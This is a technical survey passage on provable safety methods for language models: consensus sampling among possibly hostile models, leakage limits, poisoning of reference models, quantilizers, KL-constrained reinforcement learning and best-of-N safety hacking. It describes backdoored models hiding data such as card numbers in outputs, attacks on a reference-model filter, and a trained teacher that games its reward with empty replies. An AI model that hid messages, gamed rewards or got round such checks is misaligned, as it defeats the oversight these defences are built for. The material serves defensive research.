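The proof starts with one round, in which the program draws y with a probability equal to the average probability that the n models give it. Multiplying by the acceptance ratio cancels that average, so the program returns y with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest probabilities. Allowing R rounds multiplies this by at most R. For any answer, the average of the s lowest probabilities can't exceed the average over the s safest models, and summing over the answers in U gives the theorem.

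Unlike VALID's certificates, the theorem covers all unsafe strings together, but its limit depends on how the safe models respond to the particular prompt.

### Three models, one of them hostile

In this example, two of the three models are safe (s = 2), and the third strongly favours a harmful answer.

| Answer | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Average of two lowest | Average of all | Chance of acceptance |
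|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First good answer | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.275 | 0.417 | 66% |
| Second good answer | 0.299 | 0.499 | 0.05 | 0.1745 | 0.283 | 62% |
| Harmful answer | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.9 | 0.001 | 0.301 | 0.3% |

Picking a model at random and returning whatever it writes would produce the harmful answer 30 per cent of the time. Consensus sampling gives these results:

| Rounds, R | No answer | Harmful answer | Proved limit |
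|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 0.10% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 30% | 0.15% | 0.2% |
| 5 | 5% | 0.21% | 0.5% |
| 10 | 0.3% | 0.22% | 1% |

The proven limit on risk keeps rising with R, but the actual risk levels off at 0.22 per cent because the program rarely reaches the later rounds.

### How often the system abstains

The column of averages of the two lowest probabilities adds up to 0.4505. This total, Z, is the chance that a single round produces an answer. The program abstains if all R rounds fail, which happens with probability (1 − Z)^R.

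A hostile model can lower Z by giving good answers no probability, but only to a point. Define the overlap of two safe models as the sum, over all answers, of the smaller of their two probabilities. Models 1 and 2 have an overlap of 0.5 + 0.299 + 0.001 = 0.8. For three models with two safe ones, Kalai and colleagues prove that

P(no answer) ≤ (1 − overlap/2)^R

In the example, the chance of abstention after five rounds is therefore at most 0.6⁵, or about 8 per cent, whatever model 3 does. With an overlap of only 0.2, the operator would need 44 rounds to guarantee an abstention rate below 1 per cent, and the risk could then be up to 44 times that of the safe models.

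The general version requires a majority of safe models. If n − s models may be hostile, it takes the overlap among the n − s + 1 safe models that match best and divides it by s. Any group of that size includes at least one of the s models that give an answer the lowest probabilities, so the hostile models can't pull the sth lowest probability below the group's lowest.

Kalai and colleagues also prove that no other rule offers a better trade-off between risk and abstention. If a rule always answers and has to work whichever s models are safe, then in the worst case it must make some answer at least 1/Z times as likely as the safe models do on average (2.2 times in the example). Abstaining reduces this multiplier in proportion, so a rule that answers half the time can at best halve it. Consensus sampling achieves the lowest possible multiplier for its rate of abstention at every R. The result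 concerns worst cases, so a system that could also recognise some harmful answers might do better in practice.

### How much a hostile model can smuggle out

The same rule limits how much information a hostile model can put into an answer. To prove this, Kalai and colleagues describe a different procedure with the same output distribution. It draws R answers from the safe models alone, and the hostile models influence only which one the user receives, if any. There are R + 1 possible outcomes, so each response can leak at most log₂(R + 1) bits.

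With five rounds, the limit is 2.6 bits per response, while a 20-digit card number takes about 67 bits. In the worst case, however, someone who collected 26 responses could recover the whole number. The limit also applies only to information that the hostile models add, so a safe model may still repeat a secret contained in the prompt.

The paper includes a small test with Janus-Pro-7B, a model that generates images. Two of the three sources produced ordinary pictures, and the third hid a fictitious card number in each of its pictures. A decoder recovered the number from all 150 of them. Across 30 prompts, consensus sampling never returned a picture with a hidden number. Its abstention rate fell from 37 per cent with one round to 10 per cent with three and zero with four.

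The two safe sources were the same model, so they overlapped completely. The hostile source gave no probability to any picture except its own, which makes Z almost exactly one half. The formula then predicts abstention rates of 50, 12.5 and 6 per cent for one, three and four rounds, and the results are consistent with those rates, given the small number of prompts. The test confirms that the mechanism works on real image probabilities, but it can't show whether two different models would overlap enough.

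### When safe models disagree

The main practical obstacle is that safe models may overlap very little, because a question can have a vast number of good answers. Suppose an answer has 20 places where either of two words would do. One safe model picks the first word 90 per cent of the time, and the other picks the second just as often. Their overlap is 0.2 for a single place but only about 8 in a million for the whole answer. If the third model gives these answers no probability, the program needs about 250,000 rounds on average to return one, even though both safe models are competent.

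Real models may overlap more than this, because a model that starts with one spelling or punctuation convention usually keeps to it. If the two models made only one such choice and stuck to it, the overlap would stay at 0.2 however long the answer was. But Vyas and colleagues found little overlap over long texts, even between models trained in the same way. Kalai and colleagues expect better results with short or tightly specified outputs, such as yes-or-no decisions and chemical formulas.

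They also suggest steering all the models towards a common distribution based on a small model that is unlikely to hide messages. For instance, large models could give it short hints or check its finished answers. This would increase the overlap but also bring back the dependence on one trusted model.

An operator can instead loosen the rule by multiplying the acceptance probability by 2^L, up to a maximum of one. The system then abstains less often, but each unit of L doubles the risk limit and allows one more bit of leakage.

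As with the earlier methods, the limit also applies to good answers. If two of three models solve a hard problem 1 per cent of the time, the combined system with five rounds can solve it at most 5 per cent of the time, even if the third model nearly always succeeds. Kalai and colleagues accept this limitation because a model that does much better than the others could also be malicious.

### Harm that the models share

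If a prompt makes all three models give the same harmful answer with probability 0.9, the acceptance ratio for that answer is 1 and the user gets it at least nine times in ten. The guarantee also fails if the operator overestimates s. If the operator sets s to 2 but only one model is safe, the two safest models in the example have an average risk of about 45 per cent, and the limit is useless for any R above 2.

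Kalai and colleagues therefore expect the method to work better against backdoors than against jailbreaks. A backdoor is a hidden trigger that an attacker plants in a model. The attacker would have to plant the same trigger in more than n − s models, whereas one jailbreak prompt often works on many models. The theorem also can't cover harms that aren't present in any single output, such as a bias that appears only across thousands of answers.

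### Reliable Consensus Sampling

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) objects that consensus sampling abstains too often, and that hostile models can make this much worse by giving good answers almost no probability, which lowers the chance that the program accepts them. The problem is serious for large groups. Suppose 51 of 101 models are safe and identical, and the other 50 give good answers no probability. Z is then about 1/51, and a system with nine rounds abstains 84 per cent of the time. The theorem on risk still holds, but the system answers too rarely to be of much use.

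The paper's alternative, Reliable Consensus Sampling, runs the same R rounds and records every refused answer with its acceptance probability. If all the rounds fail, it enters what the paper calls the trace phase:

1. Keep the refused answers with the highest acceptance probabilities, up to s of them.
2. For each one, add up the n − s largest probabilities that any models gave it.
3. Return the answer with the largest sum.

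The second step ignores the s lowest probabilities, so hostile models can't sink a good answer by giving it a low one. The system never abstains. Its proved limit is

P(output in U) ≤ R · (average risk of the s safest models) + (1 − Z)^R · ρ

where ρ is the probability that the trace phase returns an unsafe answer. The paper treats the last term as negligible because (1 − Z)^R shrinks exponentially as R grows. But (1 − Z)^R is the abstention rate of ordinary consensus sampling, which was above 70 per cent in the paper's own experiments. At that rate, the term can exceed everything else in the limit.

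With two rounds in the three-model example, the new method returns the harmful answer 24 per cent of the time, compared with 0.15 per cent for consensus sampling. With five rounds the figures are 1.5 and 0.21 per cent, and with ten they are almost equal because the trace phase rarely runs. The trace phase is likely to choose the harmful answer because model 3 gives it a probability of 0.9, the largest in the table. Hostile models can raise a harmful answer's sum as easily as they can withhold probability from a good one.

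The researchers built the safe models' probabilities from three Qwen models' outputs on two collections of harmful requests, then altered those probabilities to simulate unsafe models. They repeated each test 8,000 times. Their main measure, the safe rate, is the share of responses that come from a safe model, and abstentions lower it. The table separates abstentions from answers from unsafe models.

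| Unsafe models | Consensus: safe source | Consensus: unsafe source | Consensus: no answer | Reliable: safe source | Reliable: unsafe source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than half | 20.4% | 7.8% | 71.8% | 82.9% | 17.1% |
| Half | 15.8% | 11.7% | 72.5% | 81.5% | 18.5% |
| Colluding | 1.5% | 15.6% | 83.0% | 67.9% | 32.1% |

On average, the safe rate rises from 12.6 to 77.4 per cent, with little change in running time. But the share of requests answered by an unsafe model roughly doubles, from 11.7 to 22.6 per cent. Neither figure measures harm directly, because an unsafe model can write a harmless answer and a safe one can make a mistake.

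*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* also proposes a feedback step. When someone later judges an answer unsafe, the system identifies the model that gave that answer the highest probability and stops using it for similar requests. In the simulations, about 90 per cent of the models identified this way were unsafe. This could help an operator who can recognise harm afterwards, but not one worried about undetectable messages. In another variant, the system tosses a coin after the last failed round to decide whether to abstain or start the trace phase.

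The trace phase might make sense for a writing assistant that must always reply. For a system meant to stop hidden messages or planted flaws, abstaining is safer, because the trace phase runs when the models haven't agreed.

### How independent can the models be?

The consensus theorem assumes that enough of the models are safe on the prompt at hand. It doesn't require their failures to be independent, but independence affects how often the assumption holds. Suppose three models each fail on 1 per cent of prompts. If their failures are independent, two or more fail together on about 3 prompts in 10,000. If their failures overlap in the way that makes this most frequent, it happens on 150 in 10,000.

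Most of the evidence on whether models make the same mistakes comes from wrong answers, not harmful ones, and it shows strong correlation. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same option 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had chosen at random. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies. In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.77 among GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

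Voting can do worse than relying on one good model. On questions about Colombian law, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3 per cent, while the best single model scored 90.5 per cent. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but models with wrong answers sometimes outvoted those with the right one.

Shared failures were a problem in software engineering long before language models. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers independently write the same missile-defence program and found that the programs often failed on the same inputs. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI agents. At least two programs failed on 429 of a million test inputs, compared with 115 expected if failures were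 independent. Many of the shared failures came from hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. Even so, a majority vote among three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131.

Mixing different models helps, but only partly. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on 224 programming problems. Voting among five programs written by a mix of models achieved 44 per cent of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, compared with less than 30 per cent when one model had written all five.

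Shared training data is an obvious possible cause. *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training* (2024) examines seven of the largest open training collections, all drawn from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. *Common Corpus* (2025), however, describes a large, openly licensed collection that is nearly separate, sharing less than 2 per cent of pages with the biggest sites in FineWeb, one of the seven.

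Training models on separate data may not be enough to make them fail independently. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, gave 150 small models the same kind of safety training and recorded which prompts defeated it. The results correlated at 0.81 between models trained separately on the same data and at 0.78 between models trained on different data. Changing the data therefore made the models only slightly more independent than retraining on the same data did. The models all shared an architecture and safety data, so models from different companies could differ more.

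An operator can test whether models are independent instead of inferring it from which companies made them. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) measured how well a compression program could exploit patterns shared by two models' ordinary answers. Among 38 models, the pairs that shared the fewest patterns had about half as much excess agreement on wrong answers as the pairs that shared the most. The paper didn't test whether choosing dissimilar models improves a combined system.

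Such a choice could also make consensus sampling abstain more often, because the method needs models that agree on good answers and differ on harmful ones. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reports that different models give strikingly similar answers to open-ended questions, but similar ideas don't produce the needed overlap unless the models also give similar probabilities to the same wording. If two models both described time as a river, each in sentences the other would almost never write, the system would still abstain. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) also disputes the strength of the 2025 finding, partly because the original study had no human answers for comparison.

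These correlations matter less when one developer sabotages its own model. A secret code for hiding messages in one company's model won't appear in a competitor's just because both were trained on the same web pages. The protection is weaker if an attacker can poison a source that several developers use, since one attack could then compromise more models than the operator allowed for.

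## Attacks on the reference model and other ways it fails

Unlike consensus sampling, a system with a single reference model has no other model to fall back on. It can fail in two ways. An attacker may get as much out of it as the proved limit allows, a risk the operator accepted when choosing the threshold. The reference model may also give high probabilities to the wrong texts, in which case the limit still holds but is too high to protect anyone.

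### The attacker's problem under VALID

Someone attacking an ordinary chatbot looks for the prompt x that makes a forbidden answer y as likely as possible. Emde and colleagues show that an attacker facing VALID with a single draw has a harder problem:

maximise L(y | x) subject to L(y | x) ≤ 2^(kN) · G(y)

The cap on an answer's probability doesn't depend on the prompt, so rewording the request can't raise it. The paper's example is the harmless answer "The cow drinks milk", with three prompts that make it more or less likely. The probabilities in the table are illustrative. They assume a medical chatbot, a five-token answer, a surprisal of 9 bits per token under the reference model and a threshold of 5 bits per token. The cap is then 2²⁵ · 2⁻⁴⁵ = 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million.

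| Prompt | Generator's probability | VALID's decision | Probability that the user gets the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A request to repeat the sentence | 0.9 | Refuse | 0 |
| "What does a cow drink?" | 0.05 | Refuse | 0 |
| "Which animal drinks milk?" | 0.0000005 | Accept | 0.0000005 |

The prompt that works best on the generator alone never works here, because it raises the answer's probability far above the cap. Only a prompt that makes the answer rare can get it through. The best possible prompt would produce the answer about once in a million requests, which is exactly the certificate's upper limit. With T draws, the limit is T times as high, and it applies to each wording and each request separately.

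Emde and colleagues expect this constrained search to be harder than an ordinary attack. The cap applies to the whole answer, so an attacker can't split it into separate limits for each token. The attacker also needs to know roughly how probable the answer is under the reference model. Many generators, including the Llama model in the medical test, have public weights, but an operator can keep a custom reference model private and let users see only whether they got an answer.

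Secrecy helps, but an operator shouldn't depend on it, since refusals reveal something about the cap and outsiders may be able to train a similar model on public data. The certificate holds without secrecy, because its proof allows for an attacker who knows everything about both models. It remains unclear how hard the attack is in practice. The main experiments on VALID use ordinary dataset prompts, not prompts designed to satisfy the constraint.

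The certificate also covers an answer that begins with odd characters copied from the prompt, the attack discussed under PRISM. But the combined text is a different string with its own limit, which an operator who has certified only the plain version of a forbidden answer won't know. One defence would be to apply the acceptance test to each passage as well as to the whole answer. The original proof would still hold, since the extra tests can only add refusals, but the system would also refuse more good answers.

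### Contaminated or poisoned reference data

The guarantee is much easier to defeat by contaminating the reference model's training data. Suppose a forbidden answer has 40 tokens, each with a surprisal of 8 bits under a clean reference model. At a threshold of 5 bits per token, the guarantee limits the answer's probability to 2⁻¹²⁰. If 20 copies of the answer end up among 200,000 training documents, a model that learned the frequencies in its data perfectly would give the answer a probability of 1 in 10,000, or 0.33 bits of surprisal per token. Any threshold above 0.33 would then put no limit on the answer's probability. Real models don't learn frequencies this exactly, but a small amount of contamination could still remove the limit if the model memorises it.

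An operator could notice the problem by recomputing the limits for a list of known forbidden texts after each round of training. That check would miss a planted text that isn't on the list.

A reference model can be contaminated without an attacker. The medical reference model in VALID trained partly on Llama's own answers, so it learned to assign high probability to Llama's habits as well as its prose style. If the generator had a flaw that appeared in ordinary medical answers, the reference model would probably learn to assign high probability to that flaw too. A flaw that appears only after a secret trigger would be less likely to spread this way, because the training questions wouldn't contain the trigger.

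For the newsgroup experiment, Emde and colleagues had another Llama model clean up the documents and instructed it to keep the words and their order. They then searched the results for phrases from the instructions and found none. The search was a sensible check for one kind of error, but it couldn't show whether the model had changed the content.

The researchers chose and prepared all the training data themselves, so their results provide no direct evidence about deliberate poisoning. An operator could reduce the risk by training two reference models on separately collected documents and accepting an answer only if it passes both models' tests, because a poisoner would then have to tamper with both collections.

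### Harm outside the forbidden set

If an operator's off-topic sample contains no forged prescriptions, the operator can't quote ε as the limit for a forged prescription, although the acceptance rule may still reject one.

Emde and colleagues define the forbidden set as part of the text outside the target domain, so it can't include a dangerous answer to a medical question if that answer counts as medical text. Even if an operator added the answer, the reference model might give it nearly the same probability as a safe one. Emde and colleagues describe VALID as likely able to "shush" a model but not to align it.

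In the PRISM experiments, VALID often failed to separate false medical explanations from true ones, and it accepted some maths problems disguised as medical stories. Neither test used prompts designed to exploit the reference model, so an attacker who used them might succeed more often. A hospital would need a separate check on whether the advice is correct and safe.

### Quantilizers and their cost bound

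The generator can also put pressure on the reference model. A system that searches for the highest score will tend to find any harmful output whose score is too high. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) made an early proposal for limiting this search, the quantilizer, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduces. Taylor's paper appeared at a conference in 2016.

A quantilizer starts with a base distribution over actions, such as how likely a person is to take each one. It ranks the actions by expected utility, the score the designer has assigned, and picks one at random from the top fraction q. With q = 0.1, it draws from the best tenth of what a person might do. With q = 1, it imitates the person, and as q approaches zero it becomes a maximiser limited to actions a person might take.

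Restricting the choice to the top tenth can make an action at most ten times as likely as before. If γ(a) is an action's probability under the base distribution and Q(a) its probability under the quantilizer, then

Q(a) ≤ γ(a) / q

Multiplying both sides by any cost that is never negative, and adding up over all actions, gives

expected cost under Q ≤ (1/q) · expected cost under γ

The bound holds even if nobody has specified the harm, so it is useful when the designer has forgotten something important. It is the central inequality with 1/q in place of 2ᵏ. A 0.1-quantilizer has a maximum divergence of at most 3.3 bits from its base distribution, and a 0.01-quantilizer at most 6.6 bits.

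MIRI's announcement gives the example of a system built to make money on the stock market, with no penalty for causing a crash. Suppose one human strategy in 100,000 would cause a crash and also make the most money. A maximiser would choose it every time. A 0.1-quantilizer would choose it once in 10,000 tries and a 0.01-quantilizer once in 1,000. If an impatient operator set q to one in 100,000, the quantilizer would always choose it.

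Taylor proved that no other strategy with the same cost bound achieves a higher expected utility. The bound caps each action's probability at γ(a)/q, so the best strategy gives the highest-ranked actions as much probability as allowed and the rest none.

### When the quantilizer's guarantee fails

The bound is relative to the base distribution, so if people themselves often take harmful actions, limiting the harm to ten times theirs isn't reassuring. MIRI also describes a problem that arises when ordinary actions tend to have very good or very bad results. The harms and benefits may balance out for a person, but a quantilizer could keep or even multiply the harms while losing the benefits.

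*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) compares the performance guarantees of quantilization and pure imitation. Suppose the score never underrates an action and overrates the human demonstrators' actions by m points on average. A quantilizer's true performance is at least its average score minus m/q, while pure imitation achieves at least the demonstrators' average score minus m. With m = 2 and q = 0.1, average true performance could be as much as 20 points below the average score for the quantilizer and 2 points below for the imitator. The quantilizer therefore has the better guarantee only if its average score is more than 18 points higher than the demonstrators'.

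If the score can also underrate actions without limit, the quantilizer has no guarantee and only imitation has one. Any system that takes an action no demonstrator would take can also do arbitrarily badly. Carey points out that these systems include many methods that choose the action with the highest weighted sum of reward and similarity to a human.

Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated control tasks with deliberately flawed scores. Systems trained to maximise the scores exploited the flaws. A car stayed on a hill instead of driving to the finish line, a hopping robot leaned forward until it fell over, and a pinball player trapped the ball between two bumpers. The quantilizers did better than these systems on all three tasks.

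The quantilizers did less well against plain imitation. On the hopping task, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 clearly beat the imitator, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than the imitator on the other two tasks. The theory provided a guarantee only for pinball, so the guarantee was a poor guide to where the method would help. The quantilizers also had to learn from samples of human play, which can introduce errors that the theorem does not cover.

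Repeated decisions weaken the bound much as repeated answers weaken near access-freeness. A 0.1-quantilizer that makes ten separate choices can produce a particular sequence up to 10¹⁰ times as often as a person would. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilization to sequences of decisions and gives an efficient algorithm, but it assumes that the harm from each decision is independent of the others. That assumption fails if each trade looks normal but the trades together corner a market.

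### An imitation of a trusted person

Quantilizers need a base distribution, which in practice would usually be a model that imitates people. Modern chatbots also start from such a model. Developers train it to predict text, then use reinforcement learning to increase a reward, often with a penalty on the KL divergence from the original model. The penalty is supposed to keep the system from doing anything that the people it imitates wouldn't do.

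*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that this reasoning has a gap. (This is Michael Cohen, not the Cohen who proposed the clean-room definition.) Suppose a trusted employee would never delete a certain file, and a model trained to imitate the employee gives deletion a probability of 1 per cent. The KL divergence of the employee from the model is only about 0.015 bits, so the imitation is excellent by the usual training measure. A system that deletes the file 1 per cent of the time has zero divergence from the model but infinite divergence from the employee. A limit of 6.6 bits on divergence from the model would allow the system to delete the file every time.

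Closeness to an imitator therefore doesn't imply closeness to the person. Switching from KL divergence to the maximum divergence wouldn't fix this, because a 6.6-bit cap on the ratio would also allow deletion every time.

### Why unfamiliar situations are the weak point

A careful imitator can't give every unwanted action a probability of zero, because its data don't show what the person would do in a situation that has never come up. Cohen and colleagues make this precise with an idealised imitator that uses every possible computer program as a candidate explanation of the person's behaviour. It starts by giving each program of length l a weight of 2⁻ˡ, so shorter explanations are initially more credible, and then updates these weights on the data by Bayes' rule.

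For any program that predicts the person well, there is a slightly longer program that makes the same predictions until some event E happens, then predicts actions that achieve a nearly maximal reward. If E has never happened, both programs fit all past data equally well. If the extra instructions take Δ bits, the longer program keeps at least 2^(−Δ) times the weight of the shorter one.

The imitator therefore reserves at least a share of about 2^(−Δ) of its probability for reward-seeking behaviour after E. A system trained for reward can adopt that behaviour at a total cost of about Δ bits of KL divergence, where

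Δ = d + K(U) + K(E) + K(v · p)

K is the length of the shortest program that describes something. U is the reward to be maximised, E is the new event, v is the level of reward the system aims for, and p is the probability the imitator gave to the history so far. The constant d covers the code for searching through plans. The total is small when the reward and the event are simple, and it does not grow as the system continues to act. If Δ were 200 bits, for example, a budget of 2 bits per token would cover it after 100 tokens.

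More training data helps surprisingly little, because some simple events will still never have happened. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest new event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this with self-driving cars, which keep encountering unfamiliar road conditions despite enormous datasets.

Other measures of closeness can be worse than KL divergence. If the limit is on total variation distance, the only actions that become more likely are those that maximise the reward, even when the base model imitates the trusted person perfectly. A finite KL divergence at least rules out any action that the base model gives zero probability.

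The theorem concerns an imitator that nobody could build, and real models may not have the same bias toward short programs. The theorem shows that a nearly optimal policy fits within the budget, but not that training would find it. An experiment with a real language model tests part of the argument.

### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues set up conversations between a teacher and a student. Mixtral 8x7B, an open-weight model, wrote the student's lines, and they trained a second system, based on the same model, to play the teacher. The teacher's reward was the positive sentiment of the student's replies, which a small classifier scored from 0 to 1. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens, and the teacher had a KL budget of either 14.4 or 28.9 bits (10 or 20 nats) for the whole conversation.

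With the larger budget, the teacher learned to give empty replies. The student then did the same, and the classifier gave each empty reply a neutral score of 0.5. Most of the divergence came in the first few turns, after which empty replies added little because Mixtral assigned a high probability to the pattern continuing. The teacher also switched from double to single line spacing, which left room for more replies and so increased the reward. With the smaller budget, the teacher produced the same pattern only some of the time.

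GPT-3.5 compared the transcripts and rated the original model's teacher above the trained one in 85 per cent of pairs for the smaller budget and 89 per cent for the larger. Lengthening the conversations without changing the total budget left empty turns about equally frequent under the smaller budget and made them more frequent under the larger one. An operator should therefore check the budget for the whole conversation, because behaviour can change permanently even when the average per token is low. The larger budget here is about the same as the strictest one in the Anchored Decoding experiments, which was 29 bits per answer. Anchored Decoding blends two models without seeking a reward, so its good results at that budget don't show that it would work with a generator trained to exploit the reference model.

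Ten nats corresponds to a frequency of about one in 22,000, and Cohen and colleagues consider it implausible that real teaching conversations would look like this even that often. If they are right, the trained teacher was further from real teachers than from the model imitating them, as the theory predicts. But they are guessing at the frequency, and Mixtral learned from many kinds of text, where scripts with blank lines could be more common than silent lessons. Silence is also a mild failure. The experiment supports the claim that an optimiser can redirect an imitator into a simple, unwanted pattern, but it doesn't show that the most rewarding behaviour is generally simple.

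### Asking for help when predictions disagree

The proposed remedy is a more cautious imitator that Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Neel Nanda developed in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021). It keeps every explanation of the person's behaviour that is still reasonably credible and gives each action the lowest probability that any of these explanations assigns to it. In this example, three explanations remain.

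| Next action | Explanation 1 | Explanation 2 | Explanation 3 | Cautious imitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Save the file | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Rename the file | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Delete the file | 0 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0 |

The last column adds up to 0.80, and with the remaining probability of 0.20 the imitator asks a person for help, which works like abstention. CP-Δ would instead rescale the column to add up to one.

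If the correct explanation is among those kept, the cautious imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the trusted person would, so any KL budget measured from the imitator is at least as strict as the same budget measured from the person. The same is true of the maximum divergence, so in principle such an imitator could improve an acceptance rule like VALID's.

The operator chooses how many explanations to keep. Keeping more makes the correct one more likely to survive, but it also produces more disagreement and more requests for help. Under the theorem's assumptions, the sum of the cubes of the request probabilities is finite, so requests become rarer over time and their probability can't, for example, stay at a tenth forever.

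Nobody can run the exact method, because it considers every possible program. Cohen and colleagues suggest that several trained models might stand in for the set of explanations, but they hesitate to recommend this where a failure could be catastrophic. For this to work, the models would have to disagree about the dangerous action, and models with similar training often make the same mistakes. Cohen and colleagues also accept that the method would prevent some useful behaviour that people would never show.

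A commenter on the LessWrong post of *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* suggests also checking a short summary of the output. Strange outputs that stay close to the base model token by token might still look strange when summarised, whereas good ones would look normal. For example, "The teacher said nothing for the whole lesson" would stand out. The commenter notes that someone would have to test whether a model assigns lower probabilities to summaries of strange outputs. A model would also write the summary, and a strong optimiser might learn to mislead that model.

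### Choosing the best of many accepted answers

A system can exploit errors in a safety model without any further training. Many developers generate several candidate answers, discard those that a safety model rejects, and return the remaining answer that a reward model rates highest. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) calls it "safety hacking" when the returned answer passes the safety model but is unsafe.

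The risk depends on which accepted answers get the highest scores. Suppose 1 per cent of all candidates are unsafe, pass the safety model and score higher than any safe candidate. The system then returns an unsafe answer whenever at least one of these turns up. With n candidates, that happens with probability

1 − 0.99ⁿ

which is 63 per cent for 100 candidates and 99 per cent for 500. A safety model with a tenth of the errors only delays the problem, because ten times as many candidates bring the risk back to about the same level. Wachi and colleagues prove a more general version, in which the risk approaches certainty if very high scores are sufficiently more common among the unsafe accepted answers than among the safe ones.

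In a simulation, 39 per cent of candidates were safe and accepted, 1 per cent were unsafe and accepted, and the safety model correctly rejected the rest. The reward model, which ranked the accepted answers, was less reliable on the unsafe ones and sometimes badly overrated them. The share of returned answers that were unsafe rose from 2.3 per cent with one candidate to 99.96 per cent with 8,192. Picking an accepted answer at random kept the share near 2.3 per cent, so the ranking caused the increase.

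The effect was much smaller with real language models. Wachi and colleagues took 714 prompts from collections of harmful requests and sampled 256 answers to each from Qwen 2.5 7B. They used Llama Guard 3 as the safety model and a separate classifier to judge which answers were really unsafe. They tried two reward models, Beaver and Skywork, on the same answers. The table gives the share of returned answers that were unsafe and breaks down the final figure by cause.

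| Reward model | 1 candidate | 256 candidates | No safe answer accepted | Unsafe answer outscored safe ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beaver | 9.1% | 13.4% | 1.6% | 11.7% |
| Skywork | 9.1% | 6.8% | 1.6% | 5.3% |

More candidates made the system less safe with the Beaver reward model and safer with Skywork. The safety model made the same errors in both cases, so its accuracy alone can't predict the result. An operator would also have to examine how the reward model scores the unsafe answers that the safety model misses, and a good result at 256 candidates wouldn't guarantee one at 10,000. The percentages also depend on the classifier that judged the answers, which makes its own mistakes.

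VALID avoids this pressure because it returns the first accepted answer. If an operator changed it to return the highest-scoring of n candidates, the limit on the probability of returning any given answer y would be n · 2^(kN) · G(y), since the program can't return an answer it hasn't drawn. The same limit applies to n ordinary attempts, but ranking can bring the system much closer to it. Suppose each draw has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being a forbidden answer that passes the test, and nearly all other draws pass too. Returning the first accepted answer gives a forbidden one about once in 1,000 requests. Returning the highest-scoring of 1,000 candidates could give one 63 per cent of the time.

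Wachi and colleagues limit the damage by favouring high scores less strongly, so that the choice stays close to a random pick from the accepted answers. They measure closeness by a coefficient C, the average of the ratio between an answer's final probability and its probability under random choice, taken over the answers the system returns. If a share κ of accepted answers is unsafe, the final share is at most

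κ + √((C − 1) · κ · (1 − κ))

With κ = 0.01 and C = 2, this limit allows an unsafe share of about 11 per cent, however many candidates the system draws. A quantilizer that picks at random from the top half of the accepted answers would give a tighter limit, because it can at most double the unsafe share, to 2 per cent.

Neither approach removes unsafe answers that the safety model has already accepted, and the more cautious method can do worse than picking the top-scoring answer. With Skywork and 256 candidates, it returned unsafe answers 8.7 per cent of the time, compared with 6.8 per cent for picking the top score. These results all assume that the system draws its candidates independently. A program that revises its answers in response to the scores might find the safety model's errors faster, but Wachi and colleagues leave that question open.
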